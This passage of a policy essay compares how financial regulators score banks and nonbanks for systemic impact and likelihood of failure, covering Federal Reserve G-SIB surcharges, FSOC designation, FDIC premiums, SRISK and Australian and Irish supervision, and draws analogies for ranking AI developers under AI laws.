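The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, accepts the point. It reports that the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. To remove the difference, the Federal Reserve would divide most of the coefficients by 1.2. It would then adjust the coefficients every year in line with the American economy's average growth over three years, including inflation, but would not raise them in a recession. It would also make the steps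 between surcharges smaller and use yearly averages for some figures that banks now report for a single day.

Under the 2015 formula, dividing a bank's whole score by 1.2 lowers its surcharge by 0.4 percentage points if the reference bank's score stays the same. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that means $4 billion less required capital. Regulators issued the surcharge proposal with two others, and the three together would reduce the capital banks must hold by billions of dollars, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

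Whether the cut is justified depends on what counts as damage. If damage means the share of the economy that a failure would disrupt, a bank that grows in step with the economy is no more dangerous than before, and the Federal Reserve is right to adjust for growth. But its case for the factor of 1.2 rests on a comparison with method 1, which measures each bank against other large banks. If all large banks grow faster than the economy, their method 1 scores stay flat even though each bank could do more damage. The proposal shows that since 2020 the American G-SIBs have grown faster than their previous trend. Some of the rise in their method 2 scores may therefore have correctly reflected greater danger.

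The Federal Reserve also asked for views on adjusting the coefficients for inflation only. If a bank then grew with the real economy, its score would rise, and eventually so would its surcharge. Neither version would make a bank's score depend on how likely it is to fail.

The proposal was not yet final on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified to Congress. She expected to complete both the surcharge changes and the wider capital rules soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* that she expected a vote on the wider rules in December.

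### Short-term funding as a borderline case

One indicator in method 2, short-term wholesale funding, is hard to classify. It is money that a bank borrows for short periods, largely from other institutions rather than ordinary savers. It includes loans secured on bonds that the bank promises to buy back, often the next day. These lenders can withdraw their money quickly, so a bank that relies on them is more likely to run out of cash. The indicator therefore seems to measure fragility, which a ranking by damage alone should exclude.

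The Federal Reserve includes short-term funding in its ranking of banks because a bank that loses this funding can harm others. The bank has to sell assets at whatever price it can get. Prices fall, and other owners of the same assets make losses and face demands for more collateral, so they have to sell too. The more short-term funding a bank has, the more it may have to sell quickly and the further the losses spread.

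How the indicator is calculated affects whether it measures the damage a bank's failure would cause or the likelihood of that failure. Method 2 now divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. Suppose two banks each have $200 billion of this funding, after the rule's adjustments for type and maturity. One has $1,600 billion of risk-weighted assets and scores 44 points. The other has $400 billion and scores 175. Both might have to sell similar amounts of assets in a crisis, but the second bank's score is four times as high because it depends more heavily on short-term lenders. A bank can also lower its score by taking on riskier assets while its short-term funding stays the same.

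The March proposal would remove the division and base the score on the amount alone, so the two invented banks would score the same. The Federal Reserve argues that the amount measures more directly how far forced sales would spread losses. The proposal would also cut the indicator's weight from about 30% of the G-SIBs' total method 2 scores to the 20% the Federal Reserve intended in 2015, when it had little data.

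Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about removing risk-weighted assets from the calculation, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. This split is unsurprising, because JPMorgan and Bank of America have much larger risk-weighted assets and so benefit most from dividing by them. The banks' interests don't settle which version is better, but the proposed version is easier to defend for a score that is supposed to measure damage.

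The amount of short-term funding a bank has helps predict whether it will fail, but it can still belong in a damage score because more of it would make a failure worse for others. Profits don't meet that test. They help a bank survive, but high profits last year would do little to help its creditors' other borrowers after a collapse.

### Why the Oversight Council refused to predict distress

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators, can designate a financial company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve and stricter rules. The Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped a 2019 requirement to assess, before designating a company, how likely it was to get into serious financial distress. The Council gave four main reasons.

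The first reason is legal. Congress allowed the Council to designate a company if its distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Council read this to mean that it must assume the distress has happened and ask what would follow. Congress also told it to consider ten factors, none of which refers to the chance of distress. This reason matters least outside the United States, because another legislature could write a different test.

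The Council also doubted that anyone could predict distress early enough. On 10 September 2008 Lehman Brothers reported $28 billion of shareholders' equity. Two days later, experts from the largest banks could not agree on whether it was solvent, and on 15 September it filed for bankruptcy. Commercial models did little better. One widely used measure of default risk rose above 5% for Lehman about two months before its bankruptcy, and for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac about seven months before the government took control of them. For the insurer AIG it stayed below 5% until the day of the rescue. In 2006 American bank regulators listed only about 0.5% of banks as problem banks, and the industry looked safer than at any time since 1980.

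These cases are stronger evidence against using predictions for designation than against using them at all. Seven months' notice is valuable to a supervisor who already has staff inside a company and can give it orders, but it is nearly useless to a regulator that has not yet designated the company. Designation takes a long time, the Federal Reserve may then have to write rules for the company, and the company may need years to raise capital and reorganise. The Council therefore argued that waiting for measurable signs of danger would defeat the purpose of designation, which is to have protections in place before they are needed.

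Its last reason was that predicting a company's failure could help cause it. If the Council designated only companies that it thought likely to fail, lenders would treat designation as a warning and withdraw their money. Bank examiners keep their ratings confidential for the same reason. None of the Council's four designations had set off a run, and the Council expected that to remain true if designation carried no judgement about a company's health.

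Some companies and trade groups objected that a firm with no real chance of distress cannot threaten anyone. The Council replied that no such firm exists, since even a company with excellent financial management can suffer a cyberattack. Others complained that two companies with very different chances of distress would get the same treatment. The Council answered that this is true only of the decision to designate. The law requires the Federal Reserve to consider designated companies' riskiness when it writes the rules for them.

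### What carries over to AI developers

The equal-expected-impact rule and the Council's reasons come from finance. Applying them to AI developers is an analogy, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

The argument from purpose also applies well to AI developers. A government would require outside testing or protection of model weights to make a severe failure less likely, and would want the greatest reduction where a failure would do the most harm. The loop that is a problem for a surcharge based on expected damage would also arise. Suppose a law requires a developer to improve its security, and its safety rating rises as a result. If the rating counts in the ranking that decides who must obey the law, the developer could fall below the threshold and no longer have to meet the requirement that produced the improvement.

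The formula cannot be applied directly to AI developers. The Federal Reserve could estimate that three extra points of capital make a bank four times less likely to fail because it had 27 years of data on banks' profits and losses. Nobody has comparable data on how much a month of extra testing or a better-guarded data centre reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. If one developer's failure would do four times the damage of another's, the rule still implies that it should be four times less likely to fail, but a regulator could not work out which precautions would achieve that. The regulator could use a damage ranking to identify which developers need the strictest duties, but would have to rely on judgement to decide how strict those duties should be.

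Predicting failure is probably harder for AI developers than for financial companies, which at least publish audited accounts. A regulator also needs months to recruit experts and arrange access to a developer's systems, so it can hardly wait to start until it finds out that a model is out of control. But the damage a failure could cause also changes faster in AI. A bank usually takes years to double in size, while a developer can release a much more capable model within months. A regulator that ranked by damage alone would therefore still have to forecast how much harm next year's models could do.

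The argument about runs is much weaker for AI developers. A run can destroy a bank, but customers who leave an AI developer because of a poor safety rating do not make its models easier to steal or misuse, and they might even push it to take more care. A government would need a better reason than the danger of publishing ratings to keep them out of its ranking.

### How AI laws classify models and developers

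Several laws already place stricter duties on some AI models or developers than on others. They show whether legislators have let a developer's safeguards affect its classification, though they don't rank models or developers.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its size, training data, benchmark results, level of autonomy and number of users, but not its safeguards. The annex presumes a high impact on the European market once a developer has made the model available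 to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Under Article 52, a developer whose model meets the condition can try to show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Safeguards probably don't count as one of those characteristics, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and in its guidelines of July 2025 the Commission asks for evidence about what the model can do, such as benchmark results. Safeguards come under Article 55, which requires the developer of a classified model to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and protect it against theft. It would be odd if meeting those requirements could exempt a model from them. A developer could still affect the classification by making the model itself less capable.

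California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses computing power and a $500 million revenue threshold under the amendments the governor and legislature agreed to. Both laws put a developer with excellent safeguards in the same class as one with none if they train with the same computing power and have the same revenue.

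These laws support excluding safeguards more strongly than they support measuring damage the way the Basel Committee does. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Revenue partly reflects how many people use a company's products, but it also reflects whether the company can afford to comply, which is a different reason for setting a threshold. Legislators may have chosen both measures largely because they are easy to check. A threshold also puts a company just above it in the same category as one ten times larger, whereas the Basel buckets were designed to separate them.

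Ranking developers rather than models needs a separate argument, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that the strictest rules should apply to companies that meet a threshold such as a level of spending on AI research and development. Many of the dangers arise from what the company does as a whole, including how it protects its weights and research secrets and how it may use a powerful model internally before releasing it. A rule based on the computing power used to train one model can also become outdated as developers find other ways to improve performance, such as letting a finished model spend longer on each problem.

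Ranking AI developers by their total spending resembles bank regulation, where supervisors add up all of a group's activities before scoring it. Using a total suits a damage ranking because a thief who broke into a developer might take several models at once. But spending is an imperfect measure of damage, because a company that copied its competitors' methods could build a dangerous model while spending far less than they did, and the ranking would place it too low.

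### Credit for careful developers

The obvious objection to ranking by damage alone is that a careful developer gets no credit. Two developers with equally capable models and equally many users would rank the same, even if one had spent heavily on security and let outsiders test every model before release, while the other had done neither. The first might reasonably ask how its spending helped its rank.

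A developer would get credit for being careful after it is designated, which is the answer the Oversight Council gave to financial companies. Both developers would have to show that they can keep their weights safe and catch dangerous behaviour before release. The careful one could rely on work it had already done, while the other would have to hire people and perhaps delay its next model. If the careful developer did well in its first inspection, the regulator could then visit it once a year and the careless one every month. The careful developer would therefore face much less cost and inconvenience under the same classification.

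This arrangement also lets the regulator wait to judge the company's safety until it can inspect the company's systems and question its staff. An error would be easier to correct, because the regulator could change an inspection schedule without removing the company from its list.

The answer works only if the law lets the regulator treat designated companies differently from one another. American law requires the Federal Reserve to do so, and bank supervisors elsewhere can raise an individual bank's requirements. California's law gives every large frontier developer the same basic duties, so a careful company benefits mainly by finding them easier to meet. A government that copied the Basel score without letting its AI regulator vary duties would leave the careful developer's complaint largely unanswered.

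## The case for counting the likelihood of failure

The case for counting likelihood is that a regulator should spend its effort, and the companies' money, where doing so prevents the most damage, because inspectors are scarce and strict rules are expensive. A regulator that ignores likelihood until after designation has to designate and inspect every company whose failure would do great damage, including some that are very unlikely to fail.

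Suppose a regulator can send a team to only one of two AI developers, and the team would halve that developer's chance of a severe failure. A failure at the first developer would do €100 billion of damage and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so its expected damage is €100 million a year. A failure at the second would do €40 billion of damage and has a 1% chance, so its expected damage is €400 million a year. Supervision would therefore prevent €50 million of expected damage a year at the first developer and €200 million at the second. A regulator that ranked developers by damage alone would send the team to the first. If supervision costs €80 million a year, including the developer's compliance costs, supervising the first developer would cost more than it saves, while supervising the second would save more than twice its cost.

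### MetLife and the American dispute over designation

American regulators have argued for more than a decade about whether the Financial Stability Oversight Council should assess a non-bank company's likelihood of distress before designating it.

The Council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation. The Council's 2012 guidance had sorted its evidence into six categories. Three (size, interconnectedness and the lack of substitutes) concerned the damage a company's distress would do. The other three (borrowing, the risk of running short of cash, and existing supervision) concerned how vulnerable the company was to distress. With MetLife, the Council used all six to judge the damage and assumed the distress had already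 happened. Collyer ruled that the Council had changed its policy without explaining the change.

She also found that the Council had not properly estimated the losses to others and should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. An expensive designation could weaken the company it was meant to make safer, so a regulator that ignored the cost could not know whether it was doing more harm than good.

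The ruling gives only limited support to counting likelihood. Collyer objected to an unexplained departure from the Council's guidance, and an agency can usually change its guidance if it gives reasons. No appeal court settled the matter, because the government and MetLife agreed to end the appeal in January 2018.

In December 2019 the Council adopted new guidance under which it would assess the likelihood of a company's distress and designate the company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. MetLife had wanted both provisions. The Council dropped them in 2023, partly because it doubted that anyone could predict distress in time. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 guidance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reported.

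### How the Council would measure likelihood

Under the proposed guidance (Federal Register, 2026), the Council would consider the likelihood of distress when comparing the benefits and costs of designating a company. Designation achieves more if it reduces a substantial chance of distress than if it reduces a tiny one. The Council defines distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default. To judge how likely it is, the Council would examine a company's borrowing, reliance on short-term funding, exposure to other firms and potential asset losses. It would quantify the likelihood where it could.

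The Council could use market-based measures, accounting-based measures or a mixture. Its example of a market-based measure is distance to default, which is roughly the fall in the value of a company's assets that would make it insolvent, divided by the amount their value typically changes in a year. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 billion and owes $90 billion, and the value of its assets typically changes by $5 billion in a year. A fall of $10 billion would leave it with only enough assets to cover its debts, so its distance to default is two. If the yearly changes follow a bell curve, a fall at least that large happens in about 2% of years. Analysts infer the value of the assets and the size of the typical change from the company's share price. Accounting-based measures use figures from the company's books, such as its capital, in a statistical model that predicts which companies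 will get into trouble.

The Council would assess a company as if the whole financial industry were under stress and the economy were weak. In the example, suppose a crisis has cut the value of the company's assets to $95 billion and raised the typical yearly swing to $6.65 billion. The company is then only three-quarters of a swing from insolvency and has about a 23% chance of reaching it within a year. Because the Council assumes a crisis, it doesn't have to forecast one. The assumption also draws attention to the companies most likely to fail when others are already in trouble, which is when a failure does the most harm.

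The Council concedes that nobody can reliably predict the failure of a financial company. It would therefore not have to find that distress was reasonably likely before designating a company, and would use the assessment to understand what could cause distress and how much a designation would help. This partly answers the objection from 2023, because the Council would no longer have to wait for visible signs of danger. But the Council has not settled how much the likelihood would count. The draft contains no threshold to apply after an assessment, and the Council asked the public what it should be. Without one, a company's lawyers could argue that a 3% chance of distress in a severe crisis is too low to justify designation, while the Council's staff could call the same figure alarmingly high.

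Opponents expect the uncertainty to favour the companies. Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club argued in *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate firms that endanger the financial system. They are probably right, though likelihood is only one reason. The Council would also have to expect severe damage to the economy, a higher standard than the present one, and would consider an individual company only if regulators could not deal with the risky activity across the industry. The bar is already high. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, the Council has not designated a company in over a decade, and the last designated companies are no longer designated.

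The proposal does not appear to be final. On 15 July 2026, staff presented the public comments to the Council, which planned to keep working towards final guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Council discussed bank regulation and approved its budget at its next meeting, on 29 September, but *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance.

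### Deposit insurance as a working example

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American agency, has combined likelihood and damage for years. It repays depositors, up to a limit, when a bank fails, using a fund that banks pay premiums into. Congress required the premiums to reflect risk. The FDIC explained in a proposal on large banks that the law defines this risk by the probability that a bank will cause the fund a loss, the likely size of that loss, and the fund's need for revenue.

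The FDIC (2023) therefore gives a large bank two scores from 0 to 100, on which a higher number means more risk. The performance score shows how weak the bank is. Its supervisory ratings (CAMELS) make up 30% of it, its ability to withstand losses on its assets 50%, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding 20%. The loss severity score shows how much the fund would lose if the bank failed, as a share of the bank's domestic deposits. A loss of 28% or more scores 100. The FDIC combines the two scores in two steps:

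loss severity factor = 0.8 + 0.005 × (loss severity score − 5)

total score = performance score × loss severity factor

The severity factor ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, so severity can change the performance score by at most 20% in either direction. The total score must be between 30 and 90, and the FDIC can adjust it by up to 15 points for things the formula misses.

A further formula turns the total score into a premium rate. A score of 30 gives the minimum rate and a score of 90 the maximum, and the rate climbs faster as the score rises:

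rate = minimum + (1.4245 × (total score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (maximum − minimum)

In 2023 the annual assessment rate for large banks ranged from 5 to 32 basis points (0.05% to 0.32%). A bank pays this rate on its assessment base, which is roughly its assets minus its capital.

The table applies the formulas to three invented banks, each with an assessment base of $50 billion. Bank A scores 50 for its supervisory ratings, 60 for its assets and 40 for its funding, so its performance score is 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 53.

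| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 53 | 53 | 75 |
| Loss severity score | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| Loss severity factor | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Total score | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 |
| Rate (basis points) | 12.7 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Yearly premium | $63 million | $37 million | $70 million |

Banks A and B are equally likely to fail, but A pays 70% more because its failure would cost the fund more. A ranking by damage alone would put A first, but Bank C pays the most because it is more likely to fail, even though its failure would cost much less than A's.

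The calculation resembles a lender's expected loss, with the performance score standing in for the probability of default, the severity factor for the loss given default, and the assessment base for the amount lent. But the severity factor is not proportional to the damage. A failure that would cost the fund 28% of the bank's deposits has a factor of 1.2, and one that would cost 2.8% has a factor of 0.825, so a tenfold increase in the loss raises the total score by only 45%. The FDIC also counts only losses to its own fund, not the harm a failure would do to other banks and the economy.

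A bank's insurance premium can safely fall when the bank becomes safer, because the premium only charges for the risk. A capital surcharge based on expected damage would also fall, but the surcharge is itself a precaution, so lowering it would remove some of the protection that made the bank safer. For AI developers, this suggests that likelihood belongs more naturally in a fee or an insurance premium than in a ranking that decides who must protect their model weights.

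The FDIC may soon count the damage a bank's failure would cause for fewer banks. In June 2026 its board proposed to raise the size at which it treats a bank as large from $10 billion in assets to $30 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). According to S&P Global, 76 banks would move to the small-bank method, which uses financial ratios and supervisory ratings but has no loss severity score. For banks that remained large, the FDIC would reduce the assessment rate by up to one basis point if it expected their failure to cost less. Regulators also announced final revisions to the supervisory ratings, known as CAMELS, on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Regulators Finalize Changes to CAMELS Rating System*.

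### How SRISK counts fragility as part of importance

SRISK brings weakness into a measure of systemic importance without estimating the chance of failure. Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, who described it in *SRISK* (2017), define it as the capital that a financial company would be expected to lack after a severe fall in the stock market. The Council's 2026 proposal lists it among the measures that could show whether a designation had made the financial system safer. The formula is:

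SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

D is the company's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and k is the fraction of its assets that the company should fund with its own capital, often set at 8%. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of their value that the company's shares are expected to lose in the crash, which might be a 40% fall in the market over six months.

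If the crash halved the value of its shares, a bank with $920 billion of debt and shares worth $80 billion would have $40 billion of equity left. Its debt and equity would then total $960 billion. It should have equity equal to 8% of that total, or $76.8 billion, so it would be $36.8 billion short. The table compares it with two other banks whose shares would also lose half their value.

| Bank | Debt | Shares before crash | Shares after crash | SRISK |
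|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, little capital | $920 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion | $36.8 billion |
| Large, more capital | $860 billion | $140 billion | $70 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Half the size, little capital | $460 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | $18.4 billion |

Each of the two large banks has debt and shares worth $1,000 billion in total, but one has more than eight times the SRISK of the other. The smaller bank also has a higher SRISK than the large bank with more capital, though the G-SIB score's size category would rank both large banks well above the smaller one.

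Leverage explains the difference. If L stands for the sum of debt and shares divided by the value of the shares, the formula becomes:

SRISK = W × (k × L + (1 − k) × LRMES − 1)

L is 12.5 for the two banks with little capital and about 7.1 for the other. The more a company borrows for each dollar its shares are worth, the larger its capital shortfall will be after a crash. Highly indebted companies' shares also tend to fall further in a crash. This raises their LRMES, although the table holds LRMES constant.

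Fragility counts as a kind of damage when a bank's capital shortfall occurs in a crisis. In normal times, a healthy competitor can buy a bank that runs out of capital. But in a crisis the competitors are short of capital too, so each additional shortfall leaves the whole system less able to lend. Brownlees and Engle therefore treat the companies with the largest shortfalls as the largest contributors to the crisis.

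Other market measures leave out fragility. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier's CoVaR estimates how large the financial system's losses could become when a particular company is in distress. Like the Basel Committee, it assumes the company's distress, whereas SRISK assumes only a market crash and estimates how badly it would hurt each company.

SRISK depends on share prices, so a company's rank can change within weeks while its business stays the same. This dependence also makes SRISK useless for ranking AI developers. A fall in a developer's share price measures its owners' losses, but a stolen model could do enormous harm to people who own no shares in the company.

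The idea of assuming a crisis is more useful. A regulator could assume that a well-funded criminal group tries to steal each developer's model weights, and hire experts to find out how far such an attempt would get. It would not need to know how often real attempts happen. The test would measure weakness under stress, which is closer to evidence than a guess about the coming year. This is an analogy from finance, though, and no regulator has the decades of experience with it that bank supervisors have with bank stress tests.

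### Two AI developers with unequal safeguards

Suppose two AI developers have equally capable models and the same number of users, and either model could help an attacker shut down a power grid. The first developer's monitoring stops 90 of every 100 attempts to get this help, and the second's stops 50, so attackers get help from the second model five times as often. A government that treats the developers alike because a successful attack would do the same damage in either case ignores most of the difference in risk between them.

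Several writers on AI policy want to reward developers for verified safeguards. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of these bodies, which would audit them regularly. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The private body could revoke the certificate of a developer that stopped meeting the standards, and the government could revoke the licence of a private body that overlooked violations. In 2025, California legislators considered a bill, SB 813, to give certified developers similar legal protection.

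Ball's plan needs no estimate of the probability of failure, because a developer either meets the standards or does not. This makes it easier to operate than a combined score but also cruder, since a developer that barely passes gets the same protection as the most careful one. Certification also removes much of the threat of lawsuits, and that threat gives developers a reason to prevent misuse. If the standards turned out to be a poor guide to safety, the developers with the most protection might have less reason to be careful than before.

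In the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball uses a company's scale, not certification, to decide whether the strictest rules should cover it. The two proposals are compatible, since scale could bring a company under the rules and certification could affect how much liability it faces.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the results that regulators had to achieve, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. This works well for accidents that are frequent enough to count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the government would have to judge regulators by their methods, just as it would have to judge developers.

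Insurance would put a price on the difference between the two developers in the example. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for stricter liability and for requiring developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expected the second developer to cause five times as many successful attacks would want to charge it a much higher premium. The premium would combine likelihood and damage, as the FDIC's does, and the insurer would lose money if it badly misjudged either. But insurers cannot cover losses large enough to bankrupt them, and the failures that would cause such losses matter most in a ranking of systemic impact.

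None of these proposals relies on the AI Safety Index or SaferAI's ratings, which are based mainly on what companies publish. A certifier or insurer could demand access to a developer's systems before deciding. The proposals therefore support counting safety practices that an auditor has verified more strongly than they support adding today's ratings to a ranking.

### Using an uncertain estimate

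A regulator that wants to direct its effort towards the greatest expected damage has to consider how likely each AI developer is to fail, even though nobody can estimate that likelihood precisely. If the regulator ranks developers by damage alone, it gets the same order as if it had multiplied every developer's damage by the same likelihood. Leaving likelihood out therefore amounts to assuming that all developers are equally likely to fail, and few people who had examined two developers' security would believe that.

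The reply is weaker against the Federal Reserve's argument for the capital surcharge, because there the regulator uses damage to decide how unlikely a failure should be and doesn't have to assume anything about how likely it is now. The reply does apply to decisions about where to send inspectors and whether a burden is worth imposing.

Whether a rough estimate improves on the assumption of equality depends on how much developers really differ and how wrong the estimates tend to be. Suppose developers' true likelihoods typically differ from the average by a factor of 3, while estimates typically miss the truth by a factor of 5. Taking the estimates at face value would then be worse than ignoring them. The regulator can do better than either by giving them partial weight:

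weight = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the logarithm of the typical difference between developers, and e is the logarithm of the typical error. With s = ln 3 = 1.10 and e = ln 5 = 1.61, the weight is 0.32. If an estimate put one developer's likelihood of failure at ten times the average, the regulator would treat it as 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times the average. The weight would be 1 for a perfect estimate and close to 0 for an uninformative one, which would leave the regulator ranking by damage alone.

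Giving the estimates less weight works only if their errors are random. If the estimates are consistently too high for companies that disclose little, giving them less weight reduces the unfairness but does not remove it. The regulator would also need some idea of the two quantities in the formula, and nobody has measured either for AI developers.

A cruder protection is to limit how far likelihood can move a score, as the FDIC does with severity. A regulator could multiply each developer's damage score by a factor between 0.8 for the best safeguards and 1.2 for the worst. A developer with a damage score of 300 and the best safeguards would score 240 and rank below one with a damage score of 250 and the worst safeguards, which would score 300. A developer with a damage score of 150 could score at most 180 and would stay below both. However wrong the safety ratings were, they could reverse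 the order of two developers only if the higher damage score was less than one and a half times the lower.

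## The case for keeping two separate scores

Limiting how far a safety rating can move a score reduces the harm a wrong rating can do, but a regulator that sees only the combined score still can't tell why it changed, and so can't tell what to order. The developer with a damage score of 300 and the best safeguards has a combined score of 240 after the factor of 0.8. That score would rise to 300 if its safeguards slipped to average, or if it kept its safeguards but released a model that raised its damage score to 375. Slipping safeguards call for an inspection and a repair plan, while a more dangerous model calls for stricter duties for as long as the company offers it.

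The case for two separate scores is that the regulator must decide both how closely to watch a company and when to step in. The first decision should depend on systemic impact, and the second on how likely the company is to fail. Financial supervisors in several countries have recorded both scores since the early 2000s, though they have often merged them afterwards.

### Australia's probability and impact ratings

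The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, introduced a system called PAIRS in October 2002, the year after the large insurer HIH collapsed. PAIRS gave each institution one rating for how likely it was to fail and another for the damage its failure would do.

APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) sets out the method. Supervisors scored a company in twelve categories from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). For six kinds of business risk, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, they scored both the risk itself and the company's control of it, then averaged the two. An insurer that wrote risky policies (3.0) but managed them well (1.6) scored 2.3 for insurance risk. Supervisors weighted the categories by their importance to the company, scored its capital and earnings separately, and combined all the scores into one for its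 overall risk of failure, also from 0 to 4.

Unlike APRA's method, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings don't include a score for how risky the business is. Under APRA's method, a careful carrier of explosives would get a middling score instead of an excellent one because its business is risky.

APRA turned the overall risk of failure into a probability index by raising it to the fourth power:

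probability index = (overall risk of failure)⁴

Raising the overall risk score to the fourth power roughly matches how steeply default rates climb as credit ratings worsen. A company with an overall risk of 3.0 has an index of 81, about five times the index of 16 for a company at 2.0. The index compares companies with one another and is not a probability.

The impact index starts from what a company owes its depositors, policyholders or members. APRA raised it for insurers in specialised markets where customers would struggle to find a replacement, and lowered it for branches of foreign banks, which have no retail deposits. It could also move a company into a higher impact class if the company dominated a market. It then merged the two indices:

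supervisory attention index = √(probability index × impact index)

The square root doesn't change the order of the companies, so the attention index is a combined ranking, roughly by expected damage. The table shows two possible years for an invented insurer.

| Invented insurer | Overall risk of failure | Probability index | Impact index | Attention index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 2.0 | 16 | 22.5 | 19 |
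| This year, if it has become weaker | 3.0 | 81 | 22.5 | 43 |
| This year, if it has become larger | 2.0 | 16 | 114 | 43 |

The attention index more than doubles both when the insurer becomes about five times as likely to fail and when the damage its failure would do becomes about five times as large.

APRA scored impact and probability separately, but then combined them into an attention index, which it used to set priorities and plan how many staff it needed. Combining the scores does little harm to an estimate of the total workload, but the result is a poor guide to what the staff should do. In APRA's grid, a company with an impact index of 225 and the lowest probability index gets an attention index of 15, while one with an impact index of 2.25 and a probability index of 81 gets 14. The first could be a huge, sound bank and the second a much smaller lender in serious trouble.

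### From ratings to action

APRA went back to the separate ratings to decide what to do about a company. APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) describes four stances, which depended on the company's probability rating and its impact rating.

| Stance | APRA's view of the company | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sound in any conditions that APRA could reasonably foresee | Regular reviews and analysis of data |
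| Oversight | Sound for now, but with weaknesses that extreme conditions could expose | More frequent reviews, persuasion, requests for new plans |
| Mandated Improvement | A possible danger to customers or the financial system unless it changes | Higher capital requirements, limits on growth, new managers |
| Restructure | Close to collapse, or an unacceptable risk | A forced merger, loss of its licence, liquidation |

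Few companies reached the last two stances. John Laker, then APRA's chairman, said about 70% were in Normal and almost all the rest were in Oversight, according to Money Management's *30 per cent institutions require APRA oversight*.

Impact still affected these decisions. APRA supervised a company more intensively if its failure was more likely or would do more damage, so it could step in earlier at a large bank than at a small one with the same weaknesses. This blurs the division between watching and stepping in, but it is sensible because waiting too long does more damage at the large bank.

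APRA began replacing both tools in October 2020. Misconduct at a growing number of financial institutions had damaged public trust and cyberattacks had become a bigger concern, but the old categories did not explicitly cover either. The replacement, described in APRA's *Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model*, is still in use. It sorts companies into four tiers by size, complexity, substitutability, interconnectedness and how hard they would be to wind up, a list close to the Basel Committee's. The tier determines how thorough a company's risk assessment is, and the result places the company in one of five stages of supervision. A bank in the top tier therefore gets one of the most thorough assessments even if the last one found nothing wrong.

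### Ireland and the Bank of England

Ireland's central bank introduced a similar system, PRISM, in 2011, after the country's banking crisis. It put each firm in one of four impact categories, which determined how many supervisors the firm got and how often they dealt with it, according to CLMR's *Central Bank of Ireland Launches Risk Based Supervision Framework*. Supervisors also judged how likely each firm was to fail. The Central Bank of Ireland's *PRISM Impact Review* explains that they combined the two judgements into an overall risk rating.

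The Central Bank of Ireland has since retired PRISM. Its new teams supervise a firm's financial soundness, treatment of customers and defences against money laundering together, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Central Bank introduces its new supervisory approach* describes. The bank still uses impact ratings, but they are no longer the main factor in how intensively it supervises a firm. It made the change because of the pace of innovation in finance and its additional responsibilities, so the change isn't evidence that recording two scores had failed. It does suggest that a single impact category is too crude for a regulator with several aims.

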